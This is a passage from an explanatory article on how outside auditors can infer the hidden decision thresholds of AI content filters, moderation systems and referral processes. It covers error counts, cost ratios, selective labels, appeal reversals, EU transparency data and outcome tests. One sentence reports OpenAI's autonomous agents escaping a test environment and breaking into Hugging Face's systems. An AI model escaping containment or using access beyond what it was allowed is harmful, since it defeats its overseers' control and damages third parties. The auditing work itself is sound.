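# Auditing the hidden decision thresholds of deployed AI systems from their outputs

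## What a decision threshold is and what an outside auditor can see

A decision threshold is the level of evidence above which a system acts on a case. Systems that refuse requests, flag messages, remove posts or refer patients to a doctor all have one, because they must decide on evidence that is rarely conclusive. A lower threshold makes a system miss fewer cases that warrant action but act on more that don't. Companies seldom publish their thresholds, so an outside auditor has to infer them from what the system does and what happens afterwards. Many of the methods for doing this come from earlier research by economists and statisticians on the same problem, such as whether police officers search some drivers on weaker evidence than others, or whether banks demand more of some borrowers.

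A content filter is the clearest example of a decision threshold. Developers who build on Google's Gemini language models can apply an adjustable filter to them. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high for each category of harm, and the developer chooses the rating at which blocking begins. "Block few" stops only texts rated high, while "block most" stops anything rated low or above.

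Google's *Safety and content filters*, the manual for the cloud version, includes an example of a borderline request. A developer instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the reply a harassment score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as medium. The developer has chosen the strictest setting, so the filter blocks the reply. The "block few" setting would have let it through. The developer can read the score, but someone using an app built on the filter sees only that no answer came and can't tell whether the score was 0.72 or 0.99.

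### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter handles 10,000 requests and somebody later establishes, for every one of them, whether blocking was warranted. The numbers here are invented.

| | Blocking warranted | Blocking not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 450 (false alarms) | 1,250 |
| Let through | 200 (misses) | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A false alarm is a case in which the system acted when action was not warranted, and a miss is a case in which it did not act when action was warranted. The base rate, the share of all cases that warrant action, is 10%. The decision rate, the share of all cases on which the system acts, is 12.5%. The success rate is the share of acted-on cases that warranted action (800 out of 1,250, or 64%). Machine-learning researchers call this precision. Research on police searches calls it the hit rate, but signal-detection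 theory uses "hit rate" for the share of cases warranting action that the system catches (here 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests on which the system acts (450 out of 9,000, or 5%), and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests on which it does not act (200 out of 1,000, or 20%).

Requiring more evidence before blocking a request might reduce false alarms to 90, but the filter would then catch only 560 harmful requests instead of 800. Requiring less might catch 950 but cause 1,800 false alarms. Plotting the share of harmful requests caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the filter blocks nothing to the point where it blocks everything. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve, but only a filter that is better at telling harmful requests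 from harmless ones has a higher curve.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how likely a request at the middle cut-off is to warrant a block. Going from the strict setting to the middle one adds 240 warranted blocks and 360 false alarms, so 40% of the added blocks are warranted. Going from the middle setting to the loose one adds 150 warranted blocks and 1,350 false alarms, so only 10% are. If the chance of harm rises with the score, a request at the middle cut-off has a 10% to 40% chance of warranting a block, and with the bell-shaped score distributions behind these numbers the chance is 23%. This is far below the 64% success rate because the success rate also includes the obvious cases well above the cut-off, so an auditor who takes the success rate as the threshold will greatly overestimate it.

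### What each error costs

Where ought the cut-off to lie? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the standard answer. Let p be the probability that a case warrants action, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when the first quantity is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

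p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, it is 10/11, or about 91%. So a filter that blocks requests that are 90% likely to be innocent may be set correctly for its operator's priorities. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

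The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so an auditor who knows the threshold can work out that ratio. A system with threshold t behaves as if a miss were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. For the invented filter, with its threshold of 23%, the ratio is a little over three. Finding thresholds from outside is useful because it shows which errors a system's decisions treat as worse. But the ratio describes only the system's behaviour. It isn't evidence that anyone at the company weighed the two errors, and often nobody did. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, describes a cut-off of 0.5 as the usual naive choice.

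A system may also have no single threshold. In Elkan's card example, a fraud costs the bank the size of the payment, so the bank should decline large payments on weaker suspicion than small ones. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives every record its own threshold in such cases. Google's cloud filter is somewhat similar. By default, it blocks when either the probability score or a separate severity score reaches the chosen level. An auditor who fits one threshold to a system like that will get some kind of average.

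### Score, probability and policy

People say "threshold" for several things that an audit has to keep apart.

The score threshold is the cut-off on the system's internal score, and it is set in a configuration file. The score need not be a probability, even if it runs from 0 to 1. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had six general-purpose language models judge the same set of about 1,400 items as harmful or not, and all six were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single constant shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdicts, so an outsider who sees only verdicts could not have told the two sets of scores apart. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a filter with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which leaves almost no usable range for a cut-off. Scores can also change over time, and OpenAI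 warns developers that rules relying on scores from its free moderation model may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

The probability threshold is the true chance that action is warranted for cases exactly at the cut-off. The cost formula applies to this probability, not directly to the model's scores. If a model ranks cases well but exaggerates its probabilities, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the right probability.

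The policy line is the operator's rule for what should be acted on. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes OpenAI's line in some detail: a phrase like "how to shoplift" belongs to the illicit category, and hateful abuse of chess players is harassment but not hate. It also reports, for each category, how well the model separates harmful from harmless text across all possible cut-offs. It does not give the cut-off that turns a score into a flag, or a false-alarm rate. Operators commonly publish the policy line but not the threshold.

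A filter's estimate of how likely a text is to break a rule also doesn't measure how severe the breach would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may well find the second more severe.

In practice, the policy line and the cut-off can be hard to separate. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks scores of 20 or more under a strict regime, 40 or more under a moderate one and 60 or more under a loose one. A written rubric ties the score ranges to the regimes, so lowering the cut-off from 60 to 20 arguably changes what the rules forbid more than it changes the certainty required to block a text. Both kinds of change look the same from outside because each leads to more blocked texts.

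An auditor can therefore infer little from a high refusal rate alone. The operator may have set a low cut-off, or the scores may run high on certain material, so that an ordinary cut-off catches much of it. The rules may be broad, or the traffic may really be worse than elsewhere. The system may also be poor at telling the cases apart, so that even an operator with moderate priorities has to block a lot. The usual measure of this ability is discriminability (d'), the distance between the average scores of cases that do and do not warrant action, in units of the scores' spread. The invented filter has a d' of about 2.5 and catches 80% of harmful requests by blocking 12.5% of traffic. A filter with a d' of 1 would have to block about 47% of the same traffic to catch as many.

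Real systems differ both in how readily they flag content and in how well they tell harmful content from harmless. On Hu's items, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content and missed 8% of the harmful, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Llama was readier to flag, but it was also much worse at telling harmful content from harmless. The standard formula, applied to those averages, gives it a d' of roughly 0.4, compared with roughly 1.2 for OLMo. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues describe two models that differed almost entirely in their readiness to act, which researchers call the criterion. Both had to decide when to call a software tool, and they reached nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely called it and the other called it on most examples. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies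 the same distinction to refusals.

Changes in a system's outputs over time can also have causes other than the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model. The company had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier at the same time, so the drop does not isolate the effect of any change in the threshold.

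### What an auditor can ask, and with what evidence

An auditor can try to locate the threshold or test whether it is the same for two groups, topics or languages. Locating it requires true probabilities, which are hard to get. Comparing thresholds sometimes requires less information, because if the auditor misjudges the true probabilities in the same way for both groups, the errors may cancel.

However, an operator can apply one score threshold to everybody and still hold two groups to different probability thresholds, if the same score corresponds to a higher probability for one group than for the other. On the Southeast Asian material in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, two purpose-built safety filters did best with a cut-off near 0.1, on a measure that balances the success rate against the share of harmful items caught. One would expect this result if the scores ran low in those languages, but it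 does not prove that they do, because the best cut-off on that measure also depends on the base rate.

For either question, the evidence open to an outsider consists of replies to test inputs, records of real decisions, and later outcomes.

Test inputs give the auditor the most control. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often have only "black-box" interaction, in which they send inputs and read outputs. With that access, an auditor can change one word at a time and see when the answer flips. But test inputs don't show the base rate in real traffic or how many users are near the threshold. They also can't easily show which part of a product caused a refusal. An app built on Gemini may refuse because of the model's training, the adjustable filter, Google's fixed protections against harms such as child endangerment, or rules added by the developer.

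Even this access usually depends on the company's goodwill, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how limited access was after OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

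Records of real decisions show all or part of a system's actual traffic. The richest public source is the European Union's Digital Services Act database, where online platforms submit a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) counts 35 attributes in each entry. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reports that these include whether a machine detected the content and whether a machine made the decision. No field holds a score or a cut-off. Most entries cite only a breach of the platform's terms. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) assessed the format against ten questions and found nothing in it that would let a reader re-derive the decision.

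The larger gap is that the database omits content the platforms did not act on, so an auditor cannot compute a decision rate or a miss rate from it. The entries are not always reliable either. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but declared no fully automated actions in the database. The European Commission explains that these reports must also state the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. The accuracy and error figures help somewhat, but an overall error rate does not show whether the errors are mostly false alarms or misses, and the platform decides what counts as an error.

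Later outcomes, such as whether a referred patient had an emergency or a borrower repaid, come closest to the truth. But outcomes often exist only for cases decided one way, a problem known as selective labels. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The problem is usually worse for AI filters, because nobody can observe what a user would have done with the answer to a blocked request, and people seldom notice when the filter has missed a harmful one.

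## Finding out which decisions were wrong

To infer a threshold from what happened after a system's decisions, an auditor needs to know which decisions were right. How much an outsider can learn about that depends on the kind of decision and on what the system decided.

| Decision | What one can learn if the system acts | What one can learn if it does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Search a driver | Whether the driver had contraband | Nothing |
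| Turn down a loan | Nothing | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Remove a post | Whether a second reviewer agrees, usually after an appeal | Whether a second reviewer would have removed it, usually after a complaint |
| Refuse a chatbot request | Whether a reviewer agrees, but not what the user would have done with the answer | Occasionally, whether harm followed |

A police force that searches cars learns about its false alarms but not its misses. A bank learns about its misses when borrowers default, but not about its false alarms, because it can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A removed post still exists, so somebody can judge it again, though this gives a second opinion and not an outcome. Refusals are the hardest to check, because if a chatbot refuses the same question from a chemistry student and a poisoner, nothing that happens afterwards will show which of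 them was the poisoner.

### Outcomes for only some of the decisions

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, approves 700 and rejects 300, and 70 of the approved borrowers default. The auditor knows that those 70 approvals were wrong, but not how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. That number could be anything from 0 to 300, so the bank made between 70 and 370 wrong decisions. The share of its rejections that were correct could be anything from 0% to 100%.

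This is the selective-labels problem, and a larger sample does not help. With a million applications in the same proportions, the share of wrong decisions would still lie between 7% and 37%. The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of cases have no outcome. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data limit the answer to a range and only further assumptions can narrow it.

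Some assumptions are easy to accept but narrow the range very little. If rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, of whom 10% defaulted, then at least 30 of the 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted. That puts the success rate between 10% and 100%, a range still too wide to be of much use.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses Y* for the true outcome and Z for whether it was observed (1 if so, 0 if not), so the data contain only the product ZY*. Under the stronger assumption that Z carries no information about Y* among people with the same recorded attributes, the auditor can get a single number by using approved applicants to stand in for rejected applicants with the same attributes. The assumption fails if the bank's staff acted on something relevant to the outcome that they didn't record.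 The method also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. A system that applies a fixed cut-off to the recorded attributes never approves anyone on the wrong side of it, so those applicants have no approved counterparts. The bank could fix this by approving a few rejected applicants at random, but a chatbot operator could not safely do the same with requests for help with a bomb.

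Auditors can sometimes reach a verdict even when outcomes are missing. Liu and colleagues study whether some other algorithm could do better with the same information, a question regulators often face. They describe every possible algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and by the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness. An algorithm lies on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other algorithm does better on one of these three counts without doing worse on another.

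Missing outcomes make both the frontier and the existing algorithm's position uncertain, and the auditor has to fill the gaps in the same way for both. It would be inconsistent to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid when scoring the bank's algorithm but defaulted when scoring its rivals. Liu and colleagues reduce checking every consistent way of filling the gaps to an optimization problem of manageable size, for the case where unfairness is measured by the gap in decision rates, which an auditor can calculate without any outcomes. When no way of filling the gaps puts the existing algorithm on the frontier, they can construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

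This result is strong, but its error rate counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which limits its use for studying thresholds. An operator who thinks misses are ten times worse may choose an algorithm that makes more errors in total, and that algorithm could fall short of the frontier even though its threshold is exactly where the operator wants it. Liu and colleagues have also not yet applied the method to real decisions.

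### Choosing the outcome

Even complete outcome data can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, a problem researchers call label bias. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) used the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical and billing records from one hospital. That hospital automatically enrolled patients whose scores were in the top 3%.

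The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. It was fair by that measure, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the cut-off for enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

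So from the same decisions, an auditor who used costs as the outcome would have found one threshold for everyone, while an auditor who used illness would have found a higher threshold for Black patients. Which auditor is right depends on what the programme is for, and that can't be settled with statistics. Here the purpose was to help people who needed care.

The same choice comes up with refusals. An auditor could count a refusal as warranted if the request broke the operator's rules, if an answer would have made some harm easier, or if the user meant to do harm. A novelist's question about how a character might poison someone could break the rules even if the answer wouldn't make harm easier and the novelist means no harm. Only the first test matches the operator's policy, so a threshold estimated with either of the others may look strange because the operator wasn't aiming at that outcome.

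### What appeals and complaints can prove

The appeals that social media companies grant give them one large record of their own mistakes. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. They accept the usual objection that people who appeal are unlike those who don't, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of removals that were wrong. All three work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical, with no data from Meta or anyone else.

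Let D be the number of posts that an automated system removed in some period, R the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal, and F the number that were really wrong. "Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own rules. Then R ≤ F, on four assumptions:

- every reversal in the count belongs to one of the D removals;
- no removal appears in the count twice;
- the second reviewer had the same evidence and the same rules, and was no more lenient than the first;
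- a granted appeal really does identify a mistake.

Under these assumptions, every reversed removal was wrongful, so there were at least R wrongful removals. This minimum holds regardless of who appeals or why, though it will be low if few people appeal. It also holds while appeals are still coming in, since R can only grow.

The fourth assumption is the doubtful one, because platforms sometimes restore posts out of goodwill. If a share ε of the reversals are not admissions of error, the minimum becomes (1 − ε)R. Suppose the platform declared in advance an error budget b, the largest share of removals it would accept getting wrong. If (1 − ε)R/D is greater than b, the platform missed its target.

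In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts with an error budget of 3%, which allows 30,000 wrongful removals. It reverses 47,000 removals, and so admits to an error rate of 4.7%. The platform could claim to have met its target only if more than 17,000 of those reversals (36.2%) were not genuine. It could tell that it had exceeded its budget before the last appeal, because the total passes 30,000 when about 64% of the eventual reversals have arrived.

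A similar argument gives a minimum for misses. If users report posts that the system left up, and the platform then agrees that they broke the rules all along, the system missed at least that many. With 140,000 such posts and 1,000,000 removals, the system caught at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000 violating posts, or 87.7%, even if every removal was right. The platform has to count every violating post it removed, by any route, or the calculated maximum will be too low.

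If all 47,000 reversals are genuine, the success rate is at most 95.3%, but an auditor can't tell from them how much lower it is. The ratio of the 140,000 known misses to the 47,000 known false alarms also doesn't indicate the cost ratio, because each figure is only a minimum and the true numbers could have any ratio.

Comparing groups by their reversal rates is no safer, because those rates depend on how often each group appeals. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of posts in each of two languages, but speakers of one language appeal twice as often. Their reversal rate will be about twice as high even though the filter treats both groups the same. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly say that nobody should present their method as evidence about discrimination.

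A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a platform makes few mistakes either, because it may be that few users appeal or that reviewers rarely grant appeals. A platform can also lower the rate by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrong removals. In some cases the check can't find a problem at all. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2% of removals, so they will stay within a 3% budget however many removals are wrong. The count of misses has the same weakness, because a company that leaves most reports unanswered will confirm few misses, however many there are. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which the campaign group reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's European reporting system, from the account of a fictional 13-year-old.

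Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that compares reversals with an audit in which the platform's staff re-check a random sample of removals, but they found that it doesn't work. The audit gives an upper limit on the plausible number of wrongful removals, and an alarm goes off if reversals exceed it. Reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so they can exceed the limit only when the limit is too low. With a correctly calculated 97.5% limit, that happens at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is. If the removals get worse, an accurate audit will find more errors, so the limit will rise and the alarm won't go off. An alarm would suggest that the audit was faulty or that the two sets of records covered different posts.

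### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This isn't an error rate, because users choose what to appeal, but platforms admitted enough mistakes to make the appeals method worth trying.

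The law doesn't require platforms to disclose everything this method needs. In the Commission's reporting template, platforms give the accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violating content the system catches) of automated removals, and explain how they calculated them. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, platforms don't have to declare an error budget in advance, so there is no target to compare the reversals with. The law also doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could define it as the share of decisions that weren't overturned on appeal. An auditor couldn't check that figure against the appeals record, because it would be calculated from the same record.

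*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports in the common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms. The last column is calculated from those three and gives the share of assessed items that must have broken the rules if all three figures describe the same items.

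| Platform | Accuracy | Success rate (precision) | Violating items caught (recall) | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
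| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |

TikTok's row shows how the calculation works. For every 100 violating items, the system catches 93.8 and misses 6.2. At a success rate of 97.6%, it also raises about 2.3 false alarms, for a total of about 8.5 errors. An accuracy of 91.8% means 8.2 errors per 100 items overall, so about 96% of all items (8.2 / 8.5) must have been violating.

Far fewer than 96% of TikTok posts break its rules, so the company may have measured its system on a selected set, such as items it had already flagged, or used different sets for different figures. Either way, an auditor can't learn from the 93.8% what share of all violating videos TikTok catches. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items, because a system with its success rate and recall would be at least 89% accurate on any mix of violating and non-violating items, which is higher than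 the accuracy it reported. Facebook and Instagram reported success rates of 96% and 97% but an accuracy of 100%, which must be rounded, so an auditor can't use it in the calculation.

YouTube's figures for user content could all describe the same set of items, and they show that accuracy is a poor measure of performance when violations are rare. The system was right 98.9% of the time, even though it caught only about one in every 670 violating items. A system that never removed anything would have been about as accurate.

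The counts of decisions are no more dependable. Platforms report the actions they take on their own initiative under their terms of service both in these reports and in the public database of individual decisions, and the totals should match. Trujillo and colleagues found 29.95 million such actions in YouTube's report but 0.17 million in the database. For LinkedIn, the totals were 4.01 million and 0.15 million, so an auditor would calculate a reversal rate about 27 times higher using the database total than using the report's. The law also requires accuracy figures for each official language, which would help auditors compare thresholds across languages, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country, and X covered only 7 of the 24 languages.

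Even less information is available for chatbots. The actions that OpenAI counts as moderation in its report for 2024 include closing accounts, disabling shared links and removing customized versions of ChatGPT from its store, but not refusals by ChatGPT. Under the heading for accuracy and possible error, OpenAI reported that its new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, which is neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) similarly limits its data to the features of Claude.ai that the law covers, and treats the caution that Anthropic trains into its models as a separate protection.

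This may change. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the stricter rules, which include reporting every six months. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the company.

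### Asking experts to judge again

Without outcomes or appeals, an auditor of refusals can still ask experts to read the requests and decide which ones the system should have refused. This avoids selective labels as long as the experts see both refused and answered requests. But the auditor is then relying on opinions instead of outcomes, and the experts may make the same mistakes as the system.

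The invented filter from the previous section blocked 1,250 requests, 800 of them rightly. Suppose 150 of its 450 false alarms were ordinary questions about medicines, which the filter blocked because the guidance behind it misreads the policy. Reviewers who learned the policy from the same guidance will approve those blocks. They will report that 76% of the blocks were correct, instead of 64%, and a larger sample will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

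Agarwal and colleagues describe how a shared error can defeat several checks at once. If the filter, the audit team and the staff who hear appeals all misread a rule in the same way, the audit overstates the success rate and fewer decisions are reversed on appeal, so the error doesn't show up in either record. A similar problem arises when engineers tune a system on the same cases that auditors use to grade it. Reviewers with different backgrounds, test cases designed to provoke errors, and regular replacement of the audit cases reduce the problem but don't remove it.

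Outside reviewers are less likely to share a company's blind spots. The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to independent settlement bodies, and the European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. But the users who pursue a dispute that far are a small and unusual group, and not every reversal shows a mistake. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one such body overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions, sometimes only because the platform had not sent it the content.

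Outside reviewers also interpret the rules in their own way. If they read a ban on harassment more narrowly than the company intended, they will count some removals the company wanted as false alarms. The auditor may then conclude that the company acts on weak evidence, when it is acting on strong evidence of something the reviewers would allow.

### One known miss

Sometimes a miss becomes public after people have been killed. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered telling the police, but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".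 *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities.

The account had therefore crossed OpenAI's thresholds for review and for a ban, but not the one for referral to the police. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the current test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which a user can meet without naming a target, a method or a time.

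An auditor can infer that OpenAI now refers accounts it would not have referred before, because the case fell short of the old standard and meets the new one. The size of the change is unknown, and some of it may be in the policy line, since the company rewrote its description of what reviewers should look for.

The case doesn't show how often OpenAI misses dangerous users or how much risk it accepted, because a single known miss is consistent with very different attitudes to risk. We would expect one attack if reviewers had decided against referring 100 accounts that each had a 1% chance of leading to an attack, and also if they had decided against referring 10,000 accounts with a 0.01% chance each. By the formula in the previous section, holding back at 1% means treating a missed attack as at most 99 times as bad as a needless referral, while holding back at 0.01% allows a ratio of up to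 9,999.

The number of referrals doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown of them and no figure for an earlier quarter. Even a full list would be hard to score, because if the police visit someone and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one or may have been a false alarm. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on these cases in early 2027. To estimate a miss rate, an auditor would need to know how many accounts OpenAI's reviewers examined and chose not to refer, and what the users of those accounts went on to do.

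## Comparing success rates: the outcome test and inframarginality

An auditor who knows which decisions were right can compare success rates between groups. If police find contraband on a smaller share of searched Black drivers than of searched white drivers, they may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The economist Gary Becker proposed this comparison, called the outcome test, as an improvement on the benchmark test, which compares decision rates.

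### The trouble with decision rates

African Americans made up 18% of drivers on I-95 in Maryland but 80% of those the state police searched there between January 1995 and September 1996. Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, cite these figures as typical of the evidence that American courts hear in racial profiling cases. In a benchmark test, such a gap counts as a sign that the police have a lower threshold for Black drivers. But the police could apply the same threshold to everybody and still produce a gap if they see signs of drug trafficking more often in one group than in the other.

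An auditor can try to rule this out by comparing drivers who are alike in everything but race. But officers notice things that their records leave out. An Illinois police manual lists tinted windows, perfume, lawyers' business cards and the wrong amount of luggage for the trip among the signs of criminal activity. If one of these signs is more common in one group and the auditor's data omit it, race will seem to explain searches that the sign actually explains, a problem statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

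Adding variables can cause the opposite mistake. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a bank avoids lending in Black neighbourhoods. An auditor who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no difference between Black and white applicants, because the bank discriminates through its choice of neighbourhoods.

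### Becker's test

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) objected to studies of mortgage lending that compared approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. He argued that studies should instead compare the profits on the loans banks make. A bank that discriminates against Black applicants will accept a white applicant with a small expected profit but reject a Black applicant with the same expected profit. Its loans to Black borrowers should therefore earn more on average than its loans to white borrowers. Becker first developed this idea in his work on discrimination in the 1950s.

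Becker wanted auditors to look at interest rates as well as defaults, but most later work compares only success rates. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank seems to be demanding more of them. Because a police search is a burden, bias against Black drivers would instead appear as a lower success rate, which suggests that the police demand less evidence before searching them. The same is true of refusals and removals by an AI system.

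The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't have to know what the officer saw. Any suspicious luggage has already influenced the decision to search, so the auditor needs only the driver's group and the result of the search. This would suit auditors of AI systems, who seldom know what a decision was based on. But Becker's argument is about marginal cases, such as borrowers the bank only just accepted, while the test averages over all borrowers, including those the bank accepted without hesitation.

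### Inframarginality

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use a small example to show how the average success rate can mislead. In their example, white drivers are of two easily distinguished types, with either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband. Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test indicates discrimination against Black drivers when there is none.

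We can infer almost nothing about the thresholds from the data in this example. Officers would get the same results whether they required a 60% chance before searching a white driver and 10% before searching a Black driver, or 5% for white drivers and 40% for Black drivers. This problem, called inframarginality, arises because success rates depend on both the threshold and how far above it the acted-on cases lie.

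Real drivers don't come in two types, so Simoiu and colleagues give a second example, in which the chance of carrying contraband varies smoothly among the drivers of two groups, red and blue. The averages and spreads below follow from the curves they specify.

| | Average chance of contraband | Spread (standard deviation) | Threshold | Decision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, red | 35% | 9 points | 30% | 71% | 39% |
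| Situation 1, blue | 39% | 9 points | 35% | 64% | 44% |
| Situation 2, red | 35% | 9 points | 30% | 71% | 39% |
| Situation 2, blue | 34% | 18 points | 25% | 64% | 44% |

In both situations, police search red drivers more often and those searches succeed less often, so the benchmark test and the outcome test both indicate that red drivers face the lower threshold. This is correct in the first situation, but in the second, blue drivers face the lower threshold. Blue drivers' chances of being guilty are more spread out, so officers can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent. Officers let many obviously innocent blue drivers go, which keeps the decision rate down, and many of the blue drivers they search are very likely to be guilty, which raises the success rate.

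More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two situations. The records provide two numbers for each group, the decision rate and the success rate, but three quantities are unknown: the average chance, the spread and the threshold. Data from another million stops would make the 64% and the 44% more precise, but both situations would still fit them.

The police could find out which situation they are in by searching a random sample of the blue drivers they would normally let go. Given the curves in the example, they would find contraband on about 29% of these drivers in the first situation and about 16% in the second. Because of selective labels, the data normally lack these outcomes. The alternative to random searches is to add assumptions, as Simoiu and colleagues do in their statistical model.

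The second situation is also plausible. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent people who expect discrimination may become nervous when an officer stops them, and so look more like guilty people. One group may also be better at hiding contraband.

Anwar and Fang, in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, partly avoid the problem by comparing officers of different races. If no officers are prejudiced, ranking the officer groups by search rate should give the same order for every race of driver, and so should ranking them by success rate. They found no evidence in their Florida data that officers of one race were more prejudiced than those of another. But the test can't detect a prejudice that all the officers share, and an auditor of an AI system usually has only one decision-maker to study.

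### The argument that behaviour closes the gap

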